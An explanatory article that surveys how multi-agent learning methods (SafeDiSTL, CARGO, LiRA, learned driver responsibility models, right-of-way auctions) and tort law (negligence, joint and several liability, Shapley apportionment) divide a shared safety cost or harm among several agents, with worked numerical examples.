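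For example, if three robots have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1 and the charge is 2, their costs are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6. Their average is 2, so the division preserves the total charge. Each robot learns from the team's reward minus λ times its own cost, while the algorithm updates λ from the undivided cost. The split thus affects which robot changes its behaviour, but not how the price responds to a given violation. (By contrast, the method in *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) shares out the penalty according to social welfare instead of influence.)

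In the backup example, each agent's choice is yes or no, so it can't be changed slightly. For cases where the equations are unavailable, Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating sensitivities by trying changed actions. If B and C skip, changing either skip saves the record, so they split the cost equally and A gets none. If all three skip, no single change saves the record, so all the sensitivities are zero and SafeDiSTL splits the cost equally by default.

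The Shapley value gives the same shares. Because the formula multiplies them by the number of agents, each of the three skippers receives the full penalty λ, and an agent that switches to backing up on its own receives none. Backing up is worthwhile once λ exceeds 35, and λ keeps rising until then. The fallback is meant only for cases where the sensitivities contain no information, but here it fixes the problem that makes difference rewards fail. It would not help if one agent had a tiny sensitivity and the others had none, because that agent would receive the whole penalty.

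Zheng and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the method. It needs a simulator whose equations it can differentiate, which can be hard to provide for tasks with a lot of physical contact. Trying out changed actions avoids this requirement but takes many more simulations. The sensitivity also ignores the direction of an agent's influence. A robot pushing the payload away from an obstacle, but not hard enough, can get as large a share as one pushing towards it. The robot can still learn to push harder by comparing runs, but the share does not show which way to push.

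The shares also depend on how the designers describe the actions. If they rescale one robot's controls so that the same change in the command produces twice the force, its sensitivity doubles. Although the shares add up to the shared cost, learning from them may not move the policies in the direction that reduces that cost fastest. The undivided cost gives the right direction on average, but with more noise. Dividing the cost, as SafeDiSTL does, reduces this noise but introduces some bias.

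### Does splitting the cost help?

Zheng and colleagues tested SafeDiSTL on three simulated tasks, training six teams with each method. In the first task, three robots push a heavy package to a goal past one, two or three obstacles. A run counts as a safe success if the package reaches the goal and never comes too close to an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of safe successes over 500 test runs per team. The even-split column shows results for a method that measures cost as SafeDiSTL does but divides it equally among the robots, with one figure for each of two ways of updating λ.

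| Obstacles | No constraint (MAPPO) | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Even split | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.2 and 5.6 | 35.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.2 and 4.1 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 and 0.6 | 3.5 |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL succeeded about five times as often as the best constrained baseline. With three obstacles, the gap between them was 1.3 points, smaller than the standard deviation of 2.3 points across SafeDiSTL's six teams.

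The even split is a more informative comparison than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which also differ from SafeDiSTL in how they measure the cost and in training a separate policy for each robot, so their results do not isolate the effect of dividing the cost. The even-split teams were often safe but hardly ever delivered the package. With three obstacles, they kept the package clear of obstacles in 62% and 71% of runs, against 17% for SafeDiSTL, but reached the goal in less than 2%. The even split is therefore preferable only if avoiding collisions matters and delivering the package does not.

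In the second task, four agents move through two narrow passages while staying close enough together to communicate. SafeDiSTL succeeded safely in 43.9% of runs, compared with 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and at most 12.0% for any version of the even split. MAPPO-Lagrangian kept the constraint slightly more often than SafeDiSTL, in 56.6% of runs compared with 54.7%. The constraint also seems to help agents reach the goal. SafeDiSTL's agents reached it in 71.9% of runs and unconstrained agents in only 51.2%, perhaps because staying together kept SafeDiSTL's agents from bumping into obstacles.

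In the third task, unlike the others, an even split of the same cost among the agents worked better than SafeDiSTL, MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian. Six agents control the flow of traffic from outer districts into a city centre, which becomes congested above about 8,800 vehicles. Agents trained with the even split completed 78.6% as many trips as unconstrained agents, compared with 71.4% for SafeDiSTL, 47.6% for MACPO and 42.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Those three methods almost eliminated the overloads, and the even split had almost as little time over the limit.

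A plausible explanation is that every vehicle adds to the crowding in the centre, whichever district it comes from. The agents all need to make roughly the same correction, so an equal share of the cost trains each of them appropriately. Dividing the cost according to each agent's influence seems to matter most when the agents need to make different corrections, as robots moving a payload often do.

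The rule for updating λ can matter just as much. When Zheng and colleagues changed this rule for the even-split traffic agents, the agents completed as many trips as the unconstrained agents and overloaded the centre as often.

### Comparing each agent with a safer version of itself

A newer method starts from risk instead of a past violation. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) trained self-driving cars to merge from a ramp into traffic that includes human drivers. Each self-driving car has its own safety cost, but the car in danger may not be the one that caused the danger. CARGO therefore estimates how each car's actions affect the risks to the others.

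A generative model produces eight possible futures over the next five steps for each action a car could take. An action's risk is the average cost of its two worst futures. CARGO then builds a safer version of the car's policy by multiplying the probability of each action by e^(−risk) and scaling the results to sum to 1. The car's responsibility is the amount by which the risk of its actual action exceeds the average risk under this safer policy. CARGO weights this excess by the car's influence on each of the other cars and ignores any reductions in risk, so making one car safer does not offset endangering another.

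Suppose that keeping speed has a risk of 4 and braking has a risk of 1. A car that currently brakes 10% of the time would brake 69% of the time under the safer policy, which has an average risk of 1.93. If the car keeps its speed, its responsibility is 4 − 1.93 = 2.07.

Now suppose the car brakes only 0.1% of the time. The safer policy stays close to the car's current behaviour, so it brakes only 2% of the time and has an average risk of 3.94. The car's responsibility for keeping its speed is then 0.06. A car can therefore reduce its responsibility by behaving dangerously more often, much as a badly informed agent can escape blame if we judge it by its own beliefs. Measuring every car against the same fixed standard would avoid this.

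CARGO uses each car's share of responsibility to decide how much that car must reduce its risk in the next update. It caps this requirement at half the reduction the car could achieve in one update. If the cars cannot all meet their requirements while staying within their safety limits, CARGO scales the requirements down, and drops them if that fails.

In the densest simulated traffic, CARGO merged all the ramp cars without a collision in 31.0% of runs, compared with 18.7% for the best competing method, and its crash rate was 56% lower than the best competitor's. Many of the remaining runs ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge. Teng and colleagues did not compare CARGO with SafeDiSTL. The two methods solve somewhat different problems, because CARGO starts with a separate cost for each car, while SafeDiSTL divides a single cost shared by the whole team.

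## Who should give way when any of several agents could prevent the harm?

Two delivery robots meet at a corridor too narrow for both. One carries an urgent package, and the other is on its way to collect one. They avoid a collision if either one waits, so a ban on collisions does not settle which should wait. This example comes from *Who Bears the Burden?*, which introduced a training method called LiRA (Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation) in October 2026.

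If two robots might collide and neither has done anything wrong, they have only the burden of avoiding the collision to divide, not blame. Blame depends on what the agents did and what would have happened otherwise, but the burden can be divided according to how much each agent would lose by taking precautions from now on. SafeDiSTL, for example, assigns blame to the robot whose push had the most effect on a violation, even if that robot would lose far more than the others by pushing differently.

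In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident between people should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the least expense. By this rule, if waiting costs the loaded robot 10 and the empty robot 2, the empty robot should wait. In the backup example, every backup costs the same, so no agent is the cheapest avoider. If C's backup cost 20 instead of 35, the cheapest safe plan would be for C and one other agent to back up, at a total cost of 55.

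### Many stable outcomes

Self-interested agents may not find the most efficient plan on their own. If the loaded robot is already waiting, the empty one can go ahead and has no reason to change. The outcome where the empty robot waits and the loaded one goes is also stable. Both outcomes are *generalized Nash equilibria*, which are equilibria in games where a shared constraint makes each agent's allowed actions depend on what the others do.

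When agents choose amounts instead of yes or no, there can be infinitely many such equilibria. Suppose two machines share a power line that carries 14 kW. Each works best on 10 kW and loses x²/2 when it runs x kW short. If one machine takes 8 kW, the other can do no better than take the remaining 6. Any division of the 14 kW that gives each machine between 4 and 10 is therefore an equilibrium. The total loss is 9 if each gives up 3 kW, but 18 if one gives up all 6. Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, point out that the operator or algorithm that selects the equilibrium also determines how the agents share the burden of the constraint.

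Rosen's 1965 paper offered a way to select one. Each agent pays a penalty per unit of the shared resource, and the operator fixes the ratios between the agents' penalties in advance. The result is a *normalized equilibrium*. According to *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020), one exists for every set of positive ratios if the game is feasible, and it is the only one if the agents' marginal costs satisfy a further condition called strict monotonicity. (Some authors use "normalized" only for equal penalties, as *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) does.)

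Each machine on the power line cuts its use until the loss from cutting one more unit would equal its penalty, which in this example makes its cut in kW equal to its penalty. If the penalties are equal, both are 3 and each machine cuts 3 kW. If the first machine's penalty must be twice the second's, the penalties are 4 and 2, and the machines cut 4 kW and 2 kW. The line carries exactly 14 kW in both cases.

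Equal penalties can produce unequal burdens. Suppose the second machine is twice as sensitive, so that running x kW short causes it a loss of x². With equal penalties, the first machine now gives up 4 kW and the second gives up 2 kW, for a total loss of 12. Equal cuts would have caused a total loss of 13.5. Hall and colleagues state that, in general, equal penalties minimize the total loss if each agent's loss depends only on its own action. This applies Calabresi's principle one unit at a time, with each kilowatt of cuts coming from the machine that loses least by giving it up.

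So unequal penalties need a justification. They can lower the total loss if one agent's action affects another's losses, if the operator cares more about some agents' losses than others', or if the choices are all-or-nothing, as in the corridor. They may also help agents that are still learning.

### LiRA

LiRA makes the division of the penalty something that the system learns. It keeps a single penalty multiplier λ, which rises while the total cost is over budget. With N agents, agent i's penalty per unit of cost is

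N × λ × ρ_i

where ρ_i is its burden share. The shares add up to 1, so equal shares of 1/N give every agent the usual penalty λ. On the power line, λ is 3, and shares of 2/3 and 1/3 produce the penalties of 4 and 2. If there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier and can have its own set of shares.

The theorem behind the method establishes that each set of positive shares selects exactly one normalized equilibrium. As the shares change, this equilibrium changes smoothly, and every binding constraint stays exactly at its budget. Total welfare, a weighted sum of the agents' original rewards, can also change. If it is changing at the current shares, some nearby shares give higher welfare while the binding constraints stay at their budgets.

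The theorem requires several assumptions:

- Rewards and costs are smooth, each agent's reward is concave in its own choice, and the shared costs are convex. The agents must also be able to keep every cost strictly below its budget.
- The agents' marginal rewards, weighted by their shares, satisfy a strong form of monotonicity, which rules out multiple equilibria for the same shares.
- The same constraints bind throughout, with positive multipliers, and none of them is redundant.

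Neural networks violate these conditions, as *Who Bears the Burden?* acknowledges, so the theorem motivates the method without guaranteeing that it works in practice.

Unequal shares help in one of the paper's worked examples. Two agents each want one unit of two resources, but only one unit of each is available. The first agent gains when the second uses resource 1 and loses when it uses resource 2, while the second agent's interests are the other way round. Equal shares produce a total loss of 0.5. If the first agent bears three quarters of the burden for resource 1 and one quarter for resource 2, the loss falls to 0.375, and the agents still use exactly one unit of each. Equal shares are best in another example, where the agents do not affect each other's rewards and their welfare counts equally.

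Unequal shares could also help in the backup example, although the theorem doesn't cover its yes-or-no choices. Suppose again that each agent starts by backing up in 5% of runs. Under equal penalties, three agents that learn alike can end up spending about 100 on backups. With shares of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, C faces no penalty and stops backing up. A's penalty for a lost record is 1.5λ, and A's backup saves the record only if B also makes one. Backing up is therefore worthwhile for A when 1.5λ × 0.05 exceeds 35, which means λ is above about 467. The same is true for B. Each agent's backups then make the other's more valuable, until both always back up and the team spends 70, the same result as naming A and B as owners.

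### Learning the shares by looking ahead

The agents are still learning when LiRA has to choose the shares, so it judges a division by what it does to training. In the main three-building experiment, each cycle works as follows:

1. Save the current state of training and start eight separate copies from it.
2. Train each copy for two updates under the current shares, then measure the agents' total reward in new runs.
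3. Estimate how a small change in each share would have changed that reward, and adjust the shares accordingly.
4. Discard the copies, go back to the saved state, and train the real agents for ten updates with the new shares.

The lookahead must cover at least two updates to be useful. Changing the shares alters what the agents learn from the first batch of experience, but they collected that batch before the change, so only the second batch reflects their new behaviour. The estimate in step 3 includes both effects.

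*Who Bears the Burden?* compares LiRA with equal shares and with a method that learns a separate multiplier for each agent. The table shows means, with standard deviations for the rewards. The inventory task has two limits, and the table shows the tighter one.

| Task | Measure | Limit | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling 3 buildings | Reward (thousands) | – | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
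| | Electricity over the grid cap (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 | 28.44 | 28.73 |
| Inventory, 400 agents | Reward (millions) | – | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| | Cost of rejected orders (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 | 21.56 | 21.30 |
| Harvesting, 7 agents | Reward | – | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
| | Shared cost | 68 | 33.24 | 33.38 | 36.82 |
| Driving, 4 cars | Reward | – | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
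| | Safety events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 | 1.337 | 0.890 |

LiRA had the highest average reward in all four tasks, but the evidence is weak. Each average comes from three training runs, or six for driving, and results varied widely between runs. In the driving task, LiRA's lead over separate multipliers was 3.3, while the standard deviation across its own runs was about 20. In the inventory task, every method violated the constraint, exceeding the limit by about 5%. In the harvesting task, the gain came from using spare budget, and the agents were so far below the limit that there was little burden to divide.

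The building task comes closest to the theorem, because the reward rose while the average cost stayed just under its limit. But the cost varied so much (the standard deviation was 7.48 kWh) that at least one of LiRA's three runs must have exceeded it. The result also depends on the settings. *Who Bears the Burden?* reports six variations, each changing the length of the lookahead, the number of copies or the speed at which the shares move. All six exceeded the limit on average, and three produced less reward than equal shares did.

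One pair of runs shows how the gain arose. With equal shares, buildings 1 and 2 were often too cold, and building 3 was often too warm. LiRA gave the three buildings shares of 0.395, 0.387 and 0.218, respectively.

| Building | LiRA's share | Change in electricity use (kWh) | Change in comfort reward (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.395 | −37.6 | +4.43 |
| 2 | 0.387 | −32.7 | +0.48 |
| 3 | 0.218 | −18.9 | −0.03 |

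The first two buildings were extreme cases of the cheapest cost avoider, because using less electricity made them more comfortable. But this suggests that their agents had not finished learning. An agent rewarded only for comfort should learn to stop overcooling its building even without a penalty. The result Hall and colleagues state implies that equal penalties would be best once the agents had finished learning, at least in the smooth, convex case, if each building's comfort depends only on its own cooling. LiRA may therefore mostly be correcting for unfinished training in this task.

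### How human drivers divide the burden

A robot car cannot set how much human drivers do to avoid a collision, but it can try to learn how drivers usually divide that effort. Several groups do this with a *control barrier function*, which combines a measure of safety, such as the gap between two cars minus the smallest gap allowed, with a limit on how fast that measure may fall. The limit becomes stricter as the gap closes, so cars that stay within it never get too close.

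Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from its preferred action for the sake of safety. Their model finds the safe combination of actions that minimizes

sum over agents of γ_i × (departure from agent i's preferred action)²

A higher weight γ_i penalises agent i's departures more heavily, so it means *less* responsibility for that agent. Suppose two cars must reduce their closing speed by a total of 3 metres per second. If their weights are 1/3 and 2/3, the first car contributes 2 metres per second and the second contributes 1, ignoring small correction terms. The researchers look for the weights that best reproduce what drivers did.

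One model learned how drivers share the burden of avoiding a collision from recordings of pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. When a faster car came from behind and overtook, the model learned that the slower car bears more of the burden. When the cars started side by side at the same speed, sometimes one driver yielded and sometimes the other, and the model learned an equal split. That split describes neither outcome, and two cars that both half-yield may still be in each other's way.

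In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) replaced the single set of weights with a probability distribution, trained on five minutes of drone recordings from a real intersection. In the encounter they analyze in detail, the model assigned little responsibility to the car that arrived first throughout, and more and more to a later car as it approached. Versions of the model predicted the cars' positions over one second with an average error of 0.18 to 0.22 metres, compared with 0.41 metres for a prediction that assumed every car does what it prefers. However, accurate predictions are weak evidence that the responsibility shares are right. The two versions with the smallest errors had learned to give every car the same weight in every situation, because most cars in the data were driving at a steady speed.

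In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) measure responsibility as the amount a car must contribute to safety above or below an even split. If the cars' adjustments to the even split add up to at least zero and every car does its part, there is no collision. This guarantee fails if two drivers each believe the other should do more. From recordings of Boston traffic, their model learned that the car behind is more responsible than the car in front, and that a car stopped at an intersection is responsible for staying out of the way of one already crossing.

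They then tested three rules on a simulated car in 120 short scenarios.

| Rule for the robot car | Safety violations | Time off the road | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst of other drivers | 0.83% | 1.48% | 290 |
| Split the burden evenly | 2.50% | 0.59% | 309 |
| Use the learned shares | 0.83% | 0.54% | 308 |

With the learned shares, the agents were as safe as under the cautious rule and covered almost as much distance as under the even split. But if the percentages refer to scenarios, the difference in safety is one violation versus three.

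Cosner and colleagues also used the learned burden shares to assign blame. In one simulated crash, a car hit another from behind at an intersection. The researchers held the rear car responsible because it had the larger burden share and repeatedly fell short of it. In a second crash, one car turned into the path of another, which kept accelerating. They put the final responsibility on the accelerating car, although the turning car should not have pulled out, and they acknowledge that other readings are possible. Judging each driver against a burden fixed in advance avoids having to ask whether the harm would have happened anyway.

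All of these methods rely on guesses about what each driver wanted. The 2026 model assumes that every driver at the intersection wants to drive at 10 metres per second, so a driver who prefers to go slowly appears to be giving way. Drivers' habits may also be a poor rule to follow. If slower cars usually yield to faster ones, a robot car that copies the pattern could speed up to reduce how much it has to yield.

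### Do agents gain by overstating their costs?

Finding the cheapest cost avoider requires knowing what each precaution costs. A firm that runs all the agents can measure these costs, but if the agents belong to different firms, each firm has a reason to exaggerate its own.

Suppose the first machine on the power line claims that its losses are twice as large as they are. With equal penalties, it gives up 2 kW instead of 3, and the honest machine gives up 4. If both double their claims, each gives up 3 kW again, so each has a reason to exaggerate more than the other. Hall and colleagues found the same problem with two electric cars that share a charging supply of 1. With equal penalties and identical costs, each car receives 0.5. If the first car's stated cost triples, its allocation rises to 0.659. LiRA would have a similar weakness if firms supplied the reward functions, because it adds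 the rewards together.

As one remedy, Hall and colleagues discuss choosing the equilibrium that maximizes the *product* of the agents' gains over an agreed fallback. Tripling one agent's costs triples the product for every outcome, so the choice stays the same. However, this only protects against an agent multiplying all its costs by the same number, so a machine could still claim that its losses become unbearable beyond a cut of 2 kW.

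Another remedy is to auction the right of way, as *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (Corbin, Li and Rogers, 2026) proposes. Each agent pays for the loss that its presence causes the others, and agents that win less of the right of way must swerve more. In the simplest version, for the corridor, the loaded robot bids 10 and the empty robot bids 2, so the loaded robot goes first and pays 2. If the empty robot bid 12, it would win but pay 10 to avoid a loss of only 2. Neither robot can do better than bidding its true loss from delay, whatever the other bids.

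The auction still leaves the familiar problem of who keeps the payment. If the loaded robot's payment of 2 went to the empty robot as compensation for waiting, the empty robot could bid 9 and receive 9, so it would again have a reason to overstate. The right of way also goes to whoever will pay the most, which may reflect the principal's wealth more than the task's urgency. And in the full system, agents bid when a conflict begins, before they know how much swerving it will require.

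### Does the obliging agent always yield?

Corbin and colleagues tested the auction on four small robots, one of which met each of the others in turn. Under a standard controller, which minimizes the total correction in each encounter separately, this robot had to swerve a lot all three times and did almost half of the extra turning (5.2 of 10.7 radians). Each decision was reasonable by itself, but the controller kept no record of which robots had yielded before.

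In the auction, each robot valued the right of way eight times as much after every encounter. The same robot won the right of way 50% of the time in its first encounter, 71% in its second and 92% in its third. Its extra turning fell to 3.4 radians, while the total stayed almost the same at 10.7. The experiment shows that a memory of past encounters can spread the burden with almost no extra turning overall. It does not test whether the auction prevents lying, because the researchers programmed the valuations and the robots did not try to cheat.

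An agent can also yield because its designers made it considerate. Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2022), in *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences*, gave simulated robots selfishness scores, and the more selfish robot in each pair had more freedom to move. Six robots had to swap places across a circle, which caused a jam in the middle. When all six were equally selfish, the jam lasted 250 time steps and the task took 620. When three were selfish and three considerate, the jam lasted 133 steps and the task took 415. The unequal division helped the group, but the considerate robots travelled twice as far as the selfish ones during the jam.

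If each robot belonged to a different firm, every firm would want its own robot to be the selfish one. In Lyu and colleagues' method, only the ratio of two robots' scores matters, so two equally selfish cars that arrive together at a motorway merge get stuck, just as two equally considerate cars do. If every firm made its robots as selfish as possible, the robots would still avoid collisions but would lose the time that unequal shares had saved. Firms could keep that benefit by agreeing in advance to take turns yielding, as the owners of the backups could.

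## How does the law divide one harm among several wrongdoers?

Firms that never agreed who should take care, or that broke their agreement, may end up in court. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, has several rules for such cases. Under *negligence*, a party pays only if it took less care than the law requires, while under *strict liability* it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

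When several parties are liable for one harm, a separate rule determines how much the victim can collect from each. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim may collect the whole loss from any one of them, but never more than the loss in total. Under *several liability*, each wrongdoer owes only its own share. A wrongdoer that pays more than its share can usually recover the excess from the others through a right of *contribution*. Courts either make the shares equal or set them by *comparative fault*, in proportion to how badly each party behaved.

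*Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* (Kornhauser, 2013) illustrates when each rule normally applies with the example of two hunters who carelessly fire into the brush and hit the same person. If either shot alone would have killed the victim, the harm is indivisible, and both hunters are jointly and severally liable for the death. If one shot wounds an arm and the other a leg, each hunter pays only for the wound he caused.

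The choice of rule matters most when a wrongdoer cannot pay. Suppose A's and B's principals each owe 45 for a lost record worth 90, but B's principal can pay only 10. Under joint and several liability, the owner still collects the full 90, with A's principal paying 80. Under several liability, A's principal pays 45, B's pays 10, and the owner bears the remaining 35.

### Two firms and a landfill

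Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, compare the rules using a model of two firms, Row and Column, that dump hazardous waste in the same landfill. The waste may leak, and each extra tonne does more damage than the one before. To put illustrative numbers on the model, suppose that the damage equals the square of the total tonnage and that each firm's profit depends on how much it dumps:

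| Tonnes dumped | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before damages | 60 | 76 | 90 | 102 | 110 | 114 |

Dumping more than 6 tonnes brings no further profit. The best outcome overall is for each firm to dump 3 tonnes, which yields profits of 180 and damage of 36, for a net gain of 144.

Suppose first that the rule is negligence and the court sets the standard of care at 3 tonnes. A firm that stays within the standard pays nothing. The victim bears the first 36 of damage, and negligent firms pay for anything above that. Under joint and several liability, if Row dumps 3 tonnes, a fourth tonne would earn Column 12 but add 13 to the damage, and Column would owe all 13. So Column dumps 3 as well.

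Both firms being negligent is not an equilibrium either. If each dumps 4 tonnes, they gain 24 between them and owe 28, so at least one would do better by taking care, however the court divides the damages. The same is true of any amounts above the standard, because no combination beats 3 tonnes each. The only equilibrium is therefore for both firms to take care.

Under several liability, a negligent firm pays only in proportion to its own waste. If Row dumps 3 tonnes and Column dumps 4, Column owes 4/7 of the 13 in extra damage, or about 7.4. The victim cannot recover the other 5.6, because Row was not negligent. Column gains 12 from dumping the fourth tonne, which is more than it owes, so in equilibrium only one of the two firms is careful.

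Now suppose the rule is strict liability, with shares in proportion to the amount dumped. If each firm dumps 3 tonnes, each owes 18. A fourth tonne from Column raises the damage by 13, but Column's bill rises by only 10, while Row's rises by 3. The extra tonne is worth 12 to Column, so Column dumps it, and Row has the same reason to do so. They end up dumping 4 tonnes each, for a total net gain of 140 instead of 144. Joint and several liability doesn't help here, because the victim recovers everything with or without it. As in Holmström's theorem, shares that add up to the loss leave each party bearing less than the full cost of its last unit. Negligence avoids the problem because liability then depends on each firm's conduct as well as on the damage.

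Kornhauser and Revesz describe a remedy that Miceli and Segerson proposed in 1991, charging each firm its marginal damage. If both firms dump 3 tonnes, the damage is 36. It would have been 9 without Column's waste, so Column pays 27, and Row pays the same. A fourth tonne would now cost Column the full 13 that it adds to the damage, so neither firm dumps more. A firm deciding whether to use the landfill at all also has the right incentive, because it would pay exactly the damage it adds. But the two payments total 54, which is 18 more than the damage.

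This remedy depends on each extra tonne doing more damage than the last. When all three agents skip in the backup example, both this remedy and the marginal-contribution charge collect nothing.

### When one firm cannot pay

Suppose that strict liability applies and Row has no assets. Damages cannot deter Row, so it dumps 6 tonnes. Column's choice depends on how much it has to lose:

| Column's assets | Column dumps under joint and several liability | Column dumps under several liability |
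|---|---|---|
| Less than 51 | 6 tonnes | 6 tonnes |
| 51 to 102 | 6 tonnes | 3 tonnes |
| More than 102 | 2 tonnes | 3 tonnes |

If Column is rich, joint and several liability works better. Column has to pay for all the damage, including Row's part, so it cuts its own dumping to 2 tonnes, the best response to Row's 6. The net gain is 126, compared with 123 under several liability.

If Column has assets of 80, the ranking is reversed. Under joint and several liability, if Column dumped 2 tonnes, it would earn 76 and owe 64, so it would keep 12. If it dumped 6 tonnes, it would earn 114 and go bankrupt, but it can lose only 80, so it would keep 34. Under several liability, Column would owe only 27 if it dumped 3 tonnes and would keep 63, so it has a reason to stay solvent. The net gain is then 123, compared with 84 when both firms dump 6 tonnes.

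Kornhauser and Revesz call this a *domino effect*, in which one firm's insolvency makes the other behave as if it were insolvent too. The effect occurs over a wider range of assets under joint and several liability, because that rule increases what the solvent firm owes. They report that neither rule is always better under negligence either. They note that the effect disappears in models where each firm's chance of insolvency does not depend on the other's.

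Kornhauser and Revesz show that when winning in court is uncertain, joint and several liability often leaves the victim with part of the burden of a wrongdoer's insolvency. The usual view is that it shifts the whole burden to the other wrongdoers. Suppose a victim has lost $100 and has an independent 50% chance of winning against each of two equally responsible defendants, Row and Column. If both can pay, the victim expects to recover $75. If Row has only $40, the victim expects to recover $60, and Column's expected payment rises from $37.50 to $40. Row's expected payment falls by $17.50, and the victim bears $15 of that because a victim who wins only against Row can collect just $40.

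### A duty on two of the three agents

Negligence can also work in the backup example. Suppose the law requires A and B to back up but lets C skip. If all three skip, only A and B are negligent. Under joint and several liability, they owe the whole 90 between them, or 45 each after contribution. If only one of them skips, it owes all 90. These charges are the same as when the operator names A and B as owners, so both back up.

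Under several liability, a court might divide the loss equally among the three agents that skipped. A and B would then owe 30 each, and the owner could not recover C's 30, because C did nothing wrong. Since 30 is less than the 35 it costs to back up, neither A nor B gains by being the only one to do so, and both may skip. They may also both back up, because if only one of them skipped, it would split the loss with C and owe 45. If the court instead divided the loss only among the parties at fault, A and B would owe 45 each under several liability, and the rules would no longer differ.

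What matters, then, is that the negligent parties cover the whole loss between them. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, prove this for any number of parties, assuming the law requires the efficient level of care and careful parties pay nothing:

1. In any equilibrium, each party's spending on care plus its damages is at most what proper care would cost it. Otherwise it would take proper care and owe nothing.
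2. Adding this up over all the parties, their total spending plus total damages is at most the cost of proper care by everyone.
3. The damages cover at least the extra loss that negligence caused. Total spending plus the loss is therefore no higher than it would be if everyone took proper care, which is the lowest possible total.

So every equilibrium is efficient, which also explains why Shapley charges work under negligence even though they failed in the earlier backup example. If C is allowed to skip, the Shapley value divides the loss between A and B alone, at 45 each instead of 30.

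The but-for test can undo this result. In Lando and Schweizer's example, two firms can each pollute a river. Either alone would kill 70 fish worth 1 each, and both together would kill 100. Avoiding the pollution costs each firm 49. If both pollute, each is the but-for cause of only 30 deaths. Paying 30 is cheaper than spending 49, so it is an equilibrium for both to pollute, even though saving fish worth 100 would cost only 98. If the firms instead split liability for all 100 fish equally, each owes 50 and both stop. Lando and Schweizer add that such bad equilibria may occur in practice, citing experiments on similar games in which most people first made the choice that corresponds to carelessness and moved towards the careful one only over repeated rounds.

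The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, sets aside the but-for test when several acts would each have been enough to cause the harm. Courts have not always done so. In one case that Lando and Schweizer describe, a company leased out a car with defective brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. The brakes would presumably have failed if the driver had used them, but the court did not treat the company as a cause of the injury. A's and B's skipped backups are also omissions, which courts treat more leniently than acts, so the duty deters A and B only if the court counts both failures as causes.

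As with any charge, the principals must also be able to pay. If B's principal has assets of only 10, B skips, and the record is lost even though A backs up. Joint and several liability then doesn't help the owner, who collects 10 from B's principal and has no other negligent party to sue.

### Does it matter how the negligent parties split the bill?

How the law divides damages may not matter for deterrence. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, found that if courts set the right standard of care, negligence leads to efficient care however the negligent parties share the damages. In equilibrium nobody is negligent, so there are no damages to share. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty*, explains that Landes and Posner used this result to defend courts that refused contribution. Without contribution, a party's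 expected share is the probability that the victim sues it instead of the other.

Golding shows that the effect of a sharing rule depends on what the courts know. If courts measure care with some error, and the parties cannot predict that error any better than the courts can, a suitable standard of care can usually produce efficient care under any sharing rule, although different rules may need different standards. If the parties know more than the courts, contribution can work better than no contribution.

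When the shares do not affect how careful people are, courts can choose them for fairness. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, study harms that happen in succession. They define a group's *potential damage* as the damage it would have caused without the others. They call a division of the loss unobjectionable if no group pays less than its potential damage or more than it added to the total. Game theorists call the set of such divisions the *core*.

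For example, a careless driver injures a pedestrian, causing a loss of 60. A surgeon's mistake in treating the injury adds 30, and a clinic trying to repair that mistake adds another 30. The driver alone would have caused 60. Without the driver, the surgeon and the clinic would have caused nothing, because there would have been no injury to treat.

| | Driver | Surgeon | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
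| Least that each may pay | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Most that each may pay | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 85 | 25 | 10 |
| Weighted Shapley value (fault of 25%, 50% and 25%) | 77.5 | 35 | 7.5 |
| Whole loss divided by fault | 30 | 60 | 30 |

The Shapley value divides each part of the loss equally among everyone who was needed to cause it. The driver pays the first 60 alone, the driver and the surgeon pay 15 each for the second part, and all three pay 10 each for the third. Ferey and Dehez prove that this is the only method for successive harms with three properties: the shares add up to the loss, a party that caused no immediate damage pays the same as the next party in the sequence, and nobody's share depends on damage done before they acted. The surgeon would still pay 25 in total if the original injury had been twice as bad.

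The *weighted Shapley value* also takes fault into account. If the surgeon was twice as much at fault as either of the others, the driver pays 10 of the second part and the surgeon pays 20. The driver and the clinic each pay 7.5 of the third part, and the surgeon pays 15.

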